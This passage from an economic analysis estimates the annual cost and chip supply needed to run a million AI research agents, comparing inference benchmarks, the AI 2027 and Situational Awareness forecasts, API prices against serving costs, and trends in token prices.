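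Software can change the result within weeks. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* put the cost on a GB300 at $0.080 per million tokens, at 50 tokens a second per user. vLLM's result in early September was $0.054, and a later SemiAnalysis table, *Agentic Inference Costs*, lists $0.038. At $0.038, a session-hour would cost about 54 cents. Engineers have an incentive to tune their software for this specific benchmark because its rankings are public, so a program with its own new model might have much higher costs at first.

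Measured throughput already accounts for utilization. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, each chip processed 83,000 tokens a second, but only about 3,600 were new input or output. At two operations per token for each of 49 billion parameters, the new tokens would have used under 8% of even a B200's peak 8-bit speed, excluding the extra arithmetic for looking back through the context. A planner who applied Berg and Ho's 40% training utilization to inference would need about five times as many chips as expected.

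### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run a large batch of slow copies or a small batch of fast ones. A large batch is cheaper per token because the copies share each fetch of the parameters, but every step takes longer because the chips have more KV cache to read. An operator can speed up the copies by shrinking the batch or by spreading the model over more chips, though spreading it makes the chips spend more of their time communicating. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff by searching through batch sizes and ways of splitting a model across chips. For a given cost per token, the search finds the fastest setup that the limits on arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and latency allow.

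SemiAnalysis measured the trade-off on the B300 in *Running Kimi K3 on B300* and *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*. The costs are per million tokens of all kinds, at $2.26 per chip-hour.

| Tokens per second for each user | Kimi K3: tokens per second per chip | Kimi K3: cost | DeepSeek V4 Pro: tokens per second per chip | DeepSeek V4 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.080 | 87,616 | $0.007 |
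| 50 | 6,083 | $0.10 | 71,955 | $0.009 |
| 75 | 4,650 | $0.14 | 11,247 | $0.056 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 | 8,337 | $0.075 |
| 150 | 2,075 | $0.30 | 7,588 | $0.083 |
| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 | 4,418 | $0.14 |

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, proposed a rule of thumb in 2023 for trading the number of copies for speed. Making each copy k times as fast requires dividing the number of copies by k². For example, 10,000 copies could become 100 copies running at ten times the speed. Total output falls by a factor of k, so each token costs k times as much.

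Going from 30 to 200 tokens a second makes each copy 6.7 times as fast, so by Steinhardt's rule the chips' total throughput should fall by a factor of 6.7. It fell by a factor of 3.9 for Kimi K3 and almost 20 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of DeepSeek's drop came between 50 and 75 tokens a second, where the best result switches from one piece of serving software to another, so some of the drop may be due to tuning. The rule is good enough for a first estimate, but a national program would have to measure its own model before choosing a speed.

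Speed is worth paying for when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof or a difficult bug. An agent that spends most of the day waiting for experiments gains much less from it.

### The AI 2027 example

The best-known calculation of this kind for automated researchers is in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). This paper is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean imagined a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 inference chips that a leading lab might have designed by then. Each chip would cost $600,000, have 17.8 TB of memory and read 720 TB a second. It would have about 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times the memory bandwidth.

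To get as many copies as possible, Dean put the whole model on every chip. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 5 TB. Dean set aside 1.8 TB for other purposes and gave the remaining 11 TB to the KV caches of 440 copies, which makes 440,000 copies on 1,000 chips. Each step reads the 5 TB of parameters and the 11 TB of caches, so every copy gets:

720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second

For speed, Dean spread each instance of the model over ten chips and had it serve only ten copies. The ten chips together read 7,200 TB a second, and each step needs about 5.3 TB, which gives 1,350 tokens a second. There would be 100 of these groups, for a total of 1,000 copies.

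The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them. Under Steinhardt's rule there would be 900 times fewer, so Dean's example loses about half as many copies for the same gain in speed. Dean assumed that communication among the ten chips would cause no delay, which may explain some of the difference. If the chips last four years and are always in use, each chip costs about $17 an hour. A slow copy would then cost 4 cents an hour and a fast one $17, and each token from a fast copy would cost almost 15 times as much.

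The memory arithmetic has a problem, however. Dean assumed an average context of 20,000 tokens, a model with 250 layers and a hidden dimension of 50,000, which is the number of values that represent each token within a layer. A standard KV cache stores two sets of those values per layer for every token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per value, one copy needs:

2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB

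But 11 TB divided among 440 copies is only 25 GB each. With the stated dimensions, each chip would hold 44 copies rather than 440.

The 20,000-token context also looks short now that the median request in AgentX has 142,000 tokens of input. Both changes cut the number of copies:

| KV cache and context length | Memory per copy | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's allotment, 20,000 tokens | 25 GB | 440,000 |
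| Stated dimensions, 20,000 tokens | 250 GB | 44,000 |
| Dean's allotment, 142,000 tokens | 178 GB | 62,000 |
| Stated dimensions, 142,000 tokens | 1,775 GB | 6,000 |

The copies would still run at about 45 tokens a second in every row, because the memory is always full. The fast setup is affected much less. With 250 GB per copy, its speed would drop from 1,350 to 960 tokens a second.

Dean's answer may be closer to the truth than the corrected one, because model designers have found ways to shrink the cache. In the B300 test, 1,500 GB of free memory held 43 million tokens of context, which suggests that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs at most about 35 KB per token. Dean's allotment works out to 1,250 KB per token, and the stated dimensions would require 12,500 KB. A 10-trillion-parameter model would probably need more than DeepSeek's, but current models achieve well over a tenfold reduction from the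 standard design. Such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies if the model has a compressed cache, which Dean's description does not mention.

Dean expected a lab to settle between the two extremes. The forecast for early 2027 was 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, on about 4,000 of the chips.

### Why H100-equivalents mislead for inference

An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, which has little effect on how fast a chip generates tokens. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. But in Dean's hardware table, the H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 90 GB and reads from it a third faster, so it can hold more copies and run them faster.

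The gap can be very large for a large model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that at 107 tokens a second per user, a GB300 processes 11,814 tokens a second and an H200 processes 70. The GB300 is 169 times as fast, although it counts as fewer than three H100-equivalents. Some of the gap comes from software, because engineers have done little to tune Kimi K3 for chips of the H200's generation, according to Quilici and colleagues. But when running DeepSeek V4 Pro with only a few sessions at a time, the H200 gives about as much performance per dollar as a B200.

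Which of two chips is cheaper can even depend on the model. In SemiAnalysis' cost table, AMD's MI355X, which has 1.5 times the memory of a B200, is 40% cheaper than the B200 for Kimi K3 but more than twice as expensive for DeepSeek V4 Pro. FLOPs are also hard to compare across different kinds of accelerator. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, some chips use different basic operations from Nvidia's, so one FLOP can do more work on one chip than on another.

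Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. The index compares chips on their memory and the communication between them, as well as their FLOP per second. The choice of measure makes a big difference to totals. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times over the same period.

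An index still has to assume a typical workload, and the MI355X results show how much the choice of model can matter. An index is more useful for comparing national stocks of chips than for planning one program's fleet. A program that knew which model it wanted to run could measure sessions per chip directly, as in the Kimi K3 calculation. A budget given only as "one million H100-equivalents" isn't enough to work out how many agents the chips could run.

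### API prices and the cost of serving

vLLM also calculated what its test traffic would have cost at Opus 5's API prices. The tokens that Kimi K3 processed in an hour came to $538, or about $11 per session-hour. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro's traffic is almost the same per session, as it should be for the same recorded work. Opus 5's price is therefore nearly 15 times the $0.77 that Kimi K3 costs on owned chips.

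Anthropic doesn't necessarily keep the difference, because Opus 5 is a different model and Anthropic hasn't published what it costs to serve. The vLLM team also wants to show its software at its best. If Opus 5 cost the same to serve as Kimi K3, Anthropic's gross margin on these tokens would be 93% with chips at $2.31 an hour and 68% at the November rental price of $10.85. Labs rent most of their chips on long contracts, so their real cost is probably between the two.

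Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, so:

serving cost = API price × (1 − gross margin)

Two figures from 2025 give some idea of the range of margins. DeepSeek disclosed that serving its models for one day had cost about $87,000 in chip rental, for tokens worth $562,000 at its list prices. That implies a margin of about 85%, though DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because of discounts and free use. The Information reported that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, reached about 70% in October 2025. That average includes ChatGPT subscriptions, so the margin on API tokens alone could be quite different.

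At a 70% margin, the $38 floor for OpenAI's agents corresponds to about $11 of serving cost, and at 85% to about $6. The Kimi K3 figures give a similar range. The $38 floor is about 3.4 times the Opus 5 price of a session-hour, possibly because OpenAI's agents use more tokens per hour than the agents in AgentX. Multiplying Kimi K3's cost by 3.4 to adjust for this gives $2.60 per agent-hour on owned chips and about $12 on rented ones. Both estimates depend on the $38 floor, and the second also assumes that OpenAI's model costs about as much to serve as Kimi K3, so the range of $3 to $12 is only a rough guide.

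A program that owned its model would pay the serving cost, whether it bought the chips or rented them. It would also pay for training, staff and the other expenses that a lab covers partly from its margin, but those belong elsewhere in its budget. If the government licensed a model from a lab, the price would depend on the contract. A lab that could sell the same tokens to other customers would have little reason to supply them at cost, so in that case the estimate should start from the API price.

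## Working out the annual bill for a million agents

A fleet's annual running cost is its total agent-hours multiplied by the cost per agent-hour. A million agents running day and night for a year use 8.76 billion agent-hours, so every dollar of hourly cost adds $8.76 billion to the bill. At the floor of $38 an hour derived from OpenAI's figures, the total is $333 billion. Two well-known forecasts of automated research imply much smaller bills, of about $1.6 billion and $16 billion.

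### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

In a footnote to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, another essay in the *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner estimated how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run. He assumed "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents at $1 an hour each. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's speed. To convert dollars into tokens, he used the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, $0.03 per thousand tokens. His result requires about 30 million chips:

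30 million chips × $1 = $30 million per hour

$30 million ÷ $0.03 per thousand tokens = 1 trillion tokens per hour

100 tokens per minute × 60 = 6,000 tokens per human-equivalent hour

1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 167 million human-equivalents

Aschenbrenner rounded this up to 200 million, then halved it to 100 million to leave half the chips for experiments. He was counting researchers and didn't work out what they would cost, but his assumptions are enough to do so:

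6,000 tokens × $0.03 per thousand = $0.18 per human-equivalent hour

$0.18 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1,600 per human-equivalent year

30 million chips × $1 × 8,760 hours ≈ $263 billion per year

A million of his human-equivalents would therefore cost about $1.6 billion a year. The $263 billion pays for all the chips, including the half that run experiments.

The calculation assumes that the best models of 2027 will cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. Aschenbrenner expected efficiency gains to offset the cost of running larger models, and so far he has been roughly right. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, or $30 per million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists output at $40 per million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it at $50.

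Another footnote is less convincing because it leaves out the penalty for speed. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fleet could run as about a million copies at 100 times human speed, up from an initial five times. He cited a milder version of Steinhardt's rule than the one above, in which one copy running k² times as fast replaces k³ copies. At five times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies. With k = 5, they become 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which do the work of 20 million people. But a million copies at 100 times human speed would do the work of 100 million, the same as before the speedup. He seems to have divided the number of human-equivalents by k³ instead of the number of copies. With the penalty included, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $0.90.

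### The fleet in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* forecast starts from a company's budget. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean projected that the leading AI company would spend $20 billion on compute and use 6% of its compute to run 300,000 copies for research. If that compute costs the same as the rest:

$20 billion × 6% = $1.2 billion per quarter

$1.2 billion ÷ 300,000 copies = $4,000 per copy per quarter, or $16,000 per year

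230 tokens per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.25 billion tokens per copy per year

$16,000 ÷ 7,250 million tokens ≈ $2.21 per million tokens

At $16,000 per copy, a million copies would cost $16 billion a year. The cost per copy changes little over 2027. The 6% share for the whole year is $7.2 billion for an average of 450,000 copies, which is also $16,000 each.

The forecast for the end of 2027 is less clear, because Dean gives two sets of numbers for the same 6% of compute. The summary lists about a million copies, each producing 500 words (around 670 tokens) a second. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. The copies in the summary would produce 2.6 times as much text for the same money, at about $0.50 per million tokens instead of $1.33.

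Dean also expected the model to shrink to a fifth of its size during the year, which should greatly increase the output of each chip. In the table, output per chip grows only by a factor of 1.5 between the first quarter and the last. With the summary's figures, it grows by a factor of 3.9, which is more consistent with the smaller model.

The first-quarter fleet also looks much cheaper if we price its chips directly. At $600,000 each over four years of use, its 4,000 specialized inference chips would cost $600 million a year, or $2,000 per copy. That price is lower partly because it leaves out the data center and its electricity, but mainly because Dean's chips are far cheaper for their speed than the company's average compute. The $16,000 figure is a better estimate for a program that couldn't get such chips.

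### The three bills side by side

| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | *AI 2027*, first quarter of 2027 | OpenAI floor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one agent | 100 tokens a minute | A copy writing 230 tokens a second | One agent running, at any speed |
| Cost per hour | $0.18 | $1.83 | $38 |
| Cost per year | $1,600 | $16,000 | $333,000 |
| A million agents for a year | $1.6 billion | $16 billion | $333 billion |

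The OpenAI column is a minimum at API prices. At the lognormal average of $150 per agent-hour, a million agents would cost $1.3 trillion.

The two forecasts differ because they assume different token counts and prices. An *AI 2027* copy writes 13,800 tokens a minute, the same number as 138 of Aschenbrenner's human-equivalents. It costs only ten times as much as one human-equivalent because Dean's tokens are nearly 14 times cheaper.

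The figure of 138 assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner called a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Nobody knows how to measure human thinking speed in tokens. Dean described 230 tokens a second as around 20 times human thinking speed, which implies about 700 tokens a minute for a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. The same copy could therefore count as 138, 20 or 28 people, depending on the estimate used.

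### The cost of reading

Comparing OpenAI's agents with the forecasts is harder because OpenAI published the agents' hours and spending but not their token counts. We can estimate the tokens from a typical mix of reading and writing. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over 752 tasks, the main agent used 993 million tokens and wrote only 3.6 million of them. Almost all the rest were old context reread from the cache.

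The engineer used several older models, but the same tokens would cost this much at the prices of two recent ones:

| | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 940.5 million | $188 | $940 |
| New input | 48.5 million | $484 | $485 |
| Output | 3.6 million | $145 | $181 |
| Total | 992.5 million | $817 | $1,606 |
| Total per million output tokens | | $226 | $444 |

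For Fable 5.2, the table includes the 25% surcharge Anthropic adds for storing new input in the cache for five minutes. For Astra, it counts new stored input as ordinary input. Cached input costs five times as much on Astra as on Fable 5.2 because OpenAI charges $1 per million cached tokens and Anthropic charges 20 cents.

Counting only the output, at list price, would leave out 82% of the bill on Fable 5.2 and 89% on Astra. Charging full price for all the input would inflate the bill about tenfold on Fable 5.2 and sixfold on Astra.

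One engineer is a small sample, but other evidence also shows that reading dominates. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents on 500 software problems and found that input drove the cost even with caching. Automated research may involve even more reading. In one run of *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 tried 87 statistical models. Cached input made up 185.4 million of the 186.6 million tokens it used.

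At Astra's $444 per million output tokens, $38 buys about 86,000 output tokens and all the reading that goes with them. OpenAI's agents may have used other models or read less, so this is a rough estimate. It is about twice what the agents in the AgentX recordings wrote in an hour. It also makes it possible to break down the gap:

| | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027* | OpenAI floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per agent-hour | 6,000 | 828,000 | 86,000 |
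| Cost per million tokens written | $30 | $2.21 | $444 |
| Cost per agent-hour | $0.18 | $1.83 | $38 |

OpenAI's agents write about 14 times as many tokens as Aschenbrenner's human-equivalents, and each token costs about 15 times as much. These two factors account for the whole 200-fold difference.

OpenAI's agents write a tenth as much per hour as the agents in *AI 2027*, but their tokens cost 200 times as much. A factor of about nine comes from including the cost of input, since Dean's calculation covers only output. Another factor of about three comes from using API prices instead of costs, if the gross margin is 70%. That leaves a factor of about seven for Dean's cheaper hardware and differences between the models.

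### Paying for work instead of hours

These bills don't measure how much research a million agents would do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and priced all of them as output. By that measure, an hour of human work would cost $3 to $30 with Aschenbrenner's tokens, $0.22 to $2.21 with Dean's, and $44 to $444 with OpenAI's. Dean's *AI 2027* copies become the cheapest of the three because they produce the most tokens per dollar. Aschenbrenner's human-equivalents would need at least 17 hours to do an hour of human work.

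These estimates depend heavily on what the token count includes. If it covers the tokens GPT-5 read as well as those it wrote, an hour of work at Astra's prices would cost between 16 cents and $1.60. Ord's figure of $13 an hour for GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks falls between the two ranges.

Some evidence also suggests that harder work needn't cost more per hour. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, compares the cost of AI with the cost of a person doing the same task. For tasks of the length that each model completes half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost hasn't risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models can handle has doubled about every three months. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, that cap would be $3.75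 an hour.

A million human researchers working 2,000 hours a year each would put in 2 billion hours. Matching them would cost:

- $7.5 billion at $3.75 an hour
- $152 billion at $76, the earlier starting point for an hour of useful work
- $240 billion if people did the work at $120 an hour

The $3.75 figure comes from software tasks that a computer can usually grade. Research often can't be graded this way, so $76 is a safer figure for planning, although well-defined programming work could cost much less.

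### Which assumptions move the bill most

Each row below changes only one assumption in the $333 billion estimate. The last column shows the highest bill divided by the lowest, counting the original $333 billion.

| Assumption | Change | Annual bill | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per agent-hour | From 86,000 to 6,000 or 828,000 | $23 billion or $3.2 trillion | 138 |
| Serving cost instead of API price | $3 to $12 per agent-hour | $26 billion to $105 billion | 13 |
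| Model | One that costs a seventh as much to run | $48 billion | 7 |
| Caching | None, so all input is at full price | $2.1 trillion | 6 |
| Speed | 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token | $1.7 trillion | 5 |
| Average spending per agent-hour | $30 to $150 | $263 billion to $1.3 trillion | 5 |
| Hours per year | 2,000 instead of 8,760 | $76 billion | 4.4 |
| Delayed processing | 40% discount on all work | $200 billion | 1.7 |
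| Cached input | Half as much | $235 billion | 1.4 |

The number of tokens per agent-hour affects the estimate most, and much of that number depends on how the program defines an agent. Counting one busy agent as 14 human-equivalents makes the estimated cost per researcher 14 times lower without changing what the program spends. The choices that change actual spending most are which model the program runs and whether it pays the cost of running that model or the price charged for it.

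These changes can also combine. At $12 an hour and 6,000 hours a year, a million agents would cost $72 billion. But some of the rows overlap, since running agents faster is one way to get more tokens per hour.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 40% discount for background requests that can take up to eight hours. The discount suits large sets of independent requests, such as grading thousands of results overnight. It is less useful for agents that must finish each turn before starting the next, because 100 turns that normally take an hour would take about 33 days if each took eight hours.

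Variation between runs should matter little for a fleet this large, because it largely averages out over millions of tasks. Bai and colleagues found that total tokens for the same task could differ by up to 30 times from run to run, although the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many as the cheapest.

The bill also depends on which model the agents run. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The extra tokens often didn't improve the results, because agents kept rereading and editing the same files. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, consistently guessing too low, so a program would get a better estimate by measuring a small fleet on real work than by asking its agents for a forecast.

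### Common mistakes

Mixing units causes the largest errors. If we multiplied Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents by OpenAI's $38 an hour, the bill would be $33 trillion a year, around the size of the US economy. Both numbers may be reasonable, but a human-equivalent writes about a fourteenth as much as one of OpenAI's agents. Headcounts also depend on the unit. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. It equated this to 80 million digital workers based on the speed of human thought, but only 2.4 million to 24 million based on the tokens needed to finish a task.

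Assuming that agents work full time can make the estimated bill too high or too low. A program that pays by the token would spend less than the estimate if its agents spent some of their time waiting. If the program owned its chips, it would pay for them even when they were idle, so each useful agent-hour would cost more.

Even a budget that includes input tokens can easily assume too few. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. It estimates that this would buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. At the ratio Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, about 273 to one, the same $300 would buy only about 1.4 million output tokens. A program could also undercount its own use if it relied on the main agent's logs. In the same study, those logs recorded only the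 last step of each subagent's work, so they missed about 90% of the tokens that subagents used.

Treating price as cost is the mistake most likely to affect a government budget, because API prices are public and serving costs are not. Aschenbrenner makes this mistake when he assumes that a dollar of chip time produces as many tokens as a customer can buy for a dollar. If OpenAI had a 70% margin on GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar of chip time could have produced over three times as many tokens. But he also left out the cost of reading input, and including it would have reduced the number, so his errors partly cancel. For a million agents at today's prices, the choice between price and cost changes the annual bill by more than $200 billion.

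## Checking chip supply and how the bill changes over time

A million agents would cost $26 billion to $105 billion a year at serving cost, if the program could get enough chips to run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the newest chips could produce, which gives a rough idea of how many agents the world could run.

### How many agents the chips could run

The estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

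The method compares the time a rack of 72 chips needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data in and out of memory. Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens of input and get 1,000 tokens back. On a rack of GB200s, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds, most of it for processing the input. Moving the parameters and KV caches takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The chips can do both at once, by processing one group's input while they generate another group's output, so the total time is whichever is longer:

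time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two times are equal at 869 users. The rack then produces 869,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 670,000 a second. With more users, each gets slower output and the rack's total output stays the same.

Epoch AI fitted its full calculation to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached only about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. That lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The table shows the totals for all the racks and how many agents they could support if each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing.

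| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

From the first row to the last, the input grows 16-fold but the output falls 40-fold. A longer context has more tokens to process, and each token takes more arithmetic because the model has more earlier text to look back through.

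The last row is closest to how research agents work. Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas an agent can take most of its input from the cache, so the chips might support more agents than this. But Kimi K2.6 is less than half the size of Kimi K3, and a program would probably want to run a model at least as large as K3.

The estimate can be checked against the vLLM test of Kimi K3, which ran three sessions per GB300. At that rate, 3.4 million chips would run about 10 million sessions if the GB200s did as well as the GB300s. The match is partly luck, because those sessions averaged only about 12 written tokens a second, including time spent pausing and reading. Still, both methods suggest that the newest chips at the end of 2025 could have run a large model for millions of agents, but not hundreds of millions. The other 60% of the world's computing power would add to the total, but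 probably by less than its share, because it includes older chips that run large models poorly.

### What one program could get

No single program would have all those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the AI compute then in operation. The GB200s and GB300s in the supply estimate come to about 8 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI had about a fifth as much. If its chips were equally good at inference, they could have run about 2 million agents with long contexts, but that would have left nothing for training, experiments or ChatGPT.

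Agents that work as intensively as OpenAI's would need more chips. The $38 floor suggests that they use about 3.4 times as many tokens an hour as the sessions in the vLLM test. At that rate, a million agents running Kimi K3 would need about 1.1 million GB300s, or 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which is well above OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI puts the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. The program would need almost four such data centers, which would cost about $135 billion.

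Supply is growing fast enough to make this much easier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times 2025 sales, the world would end the year with around 53 million H100-equivalents, and a million agents would need about 5% of them.

Capacity for running agents is growing even faster than those figures imply. It grew 4.6 times in a year by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. At that rate, the 10 million agents in the last row of the table would become 46 million a year later if they used the same model.

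But other buyers want the same chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep increasing their compute by about four times a year while the world's total roughly triples, which would double their share in about two and a half years. A program that bought its chips on the open market would compete with them for every data center. One that took over or shared the labs' chips could start much sooner, but it would displace the work those chips were already doing.

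### How quickly the same work gets cheaper

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Epoch AI found that, on six benchmarks, the price per token of matching an earlier model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions for 12 cents per million tokens. The fastest declines were all in the last year of the data, so they may not have lasted.

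A price per token can also exaggerate the savings, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. For the models with the best performance for their price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. On the science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. On SWE-bench, the software test closest to what research agents do, they had too little data to rule out the possibility that the price hadn't fallen at all.

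A program that owned its model wouldn't get the full benefit of these price cuts. Some of them come from competition, which lowers a seller's profit without lowering the cost of serving a token. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any cloud company can serve and which therefore sell for close to cost, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left an improvement of about three times a year from better algorithms. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the combined saving is:

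3 × 1.3 ≈ 4 times a year

This rate best suits a program that pays serving cost. It is still uncertain for agents because it comes from science and math questions, which don't involve reading hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier work.

### OpenAI's spending in 2026

While the same work was getting cheaper, OpenAI's researchers were spending far more. OpenAI's chart of daily inference spending by the median researcher, at API prices, has roughly these values:

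| 2026 | Dollars per day |
|---|---|
| February | Near 0 |
| April | 50 |
| June | 150 |
| Early July | 150 to 165 |
| Late August | 600 |

In October, Epoch AI estimated that researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. That can't continue for long. The floor derived earlier was $235 million a year for every 1,000 researchers. If it doubled every month, it would pass $50 billion a year in about eight months. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI only 30% of the API price, spending would reach that level in less than ten months.

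Part of the growth came from people starting to use agents. OpenAI reports that the median user in its research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. An organization can adopt agents only once, and a program designed around them would have done so from the start.

The jump in late July is more relevant to the bill in later years. Willison guesses that it began when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A better model can raise spending even at the same price per token, because people trust it with more tasks and let it work longer.

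Most of the summer's increase in spending seems to have come from more agent-hours. Agents' running time at least tripled relative to the human staff's working time between the start of June and mid-August, while the median researcher's spending rose about fourfold. If total spending rose at the same rate as the median, the cost of each agent-hour went up by less than a third. That is somewhat reassuring for a program with a fixed number of agents, because its managers would decide how many hours to pay for. But OpenAI's managers could also have set a limit, and they evidently thought the extra hours were worth the money.

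### Why cheaper tokens may not lower the bill

A price cut lowers the bill only if use grows more slowly than the price falls. If the price per token falls to a quarter and the program uses four times as many tokens, it spends the same amount.

In the wider market, use grew slightly more than enough to offset falling prices in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of large AI models, weighted by token volume, fell 39% in a month. Use would have had to grow 64% to keep spending level. It grew 79%, and spending rose 8%, after rising 40% in October. One month of data doesn't establish a trend, and some of the fall in the average price may have come from customers moving to cheaper models.

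Developers also use efficiency gains to offer better models at a similar price, so the latest models still cost at least as much per output token as GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whole benchmarks also stayed level or rose, even though the price of any given score was falling quickly, because people were testing larger models that reasoned for longer. A research program would also have reason to upgrade, since a better model might finish work that the old one couldn't do at any price.

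Buying chips makes the bill even harder to reduce. Suppose a program builds data centers for a million agents, and a year later its engineers can run the same agents on a quarter of the chips. The program has already paid for the other three-quarters. It could rent them out, but a program in a hurry would probably use them to run more agents or experiments.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in August, on a small scale and for a different reason. New security rules restricted where Astra could run, and the number of chips allocated to one kind of training work on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI says other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

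### What scarcity does to the price of a chip-hour

Demand for tokens may be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI says that the tokens Google processes and the estimated total for all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year. It projects that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year. If supply and demand started equal and these rates held for a year, customers would want about three times as many tokens as the chips could produce. If capacity grew 4.6-fold instead, they would want about twice as many.

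The two rates aren't fully comparable, because many of the extra tokens come from small models that need little compute. The shortage is more likely to affect large models with long contexts. Epoch AI estimated that the world's software engineers would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if those who already used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The chips in its estimate could produce 500 million a second at the longest context length.

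When buyers want more chip time than is available, its price rises until some of them give up or switch to smaller models. A program running thousands of copies of the best available model couldn't easily switch, so it would have to outbid the others. Rents had already risen by the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 rental had risen 40%, even though a chip that old would normally be getting cheaper. In May, Epoch AI estimated that chip-hour prices across the industry had risen about 30% since January. Anthropic was paying up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity from its competitor xAI, possibly at a large premium.

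A 30% rise in chip rents cancels about a year of hardware improvement, so costs would fall threefold that year instead of the expected fourfold. Rents can also rise while token prices fall, as happened in November, if software improves quickly enough or sellers accept lower margins.

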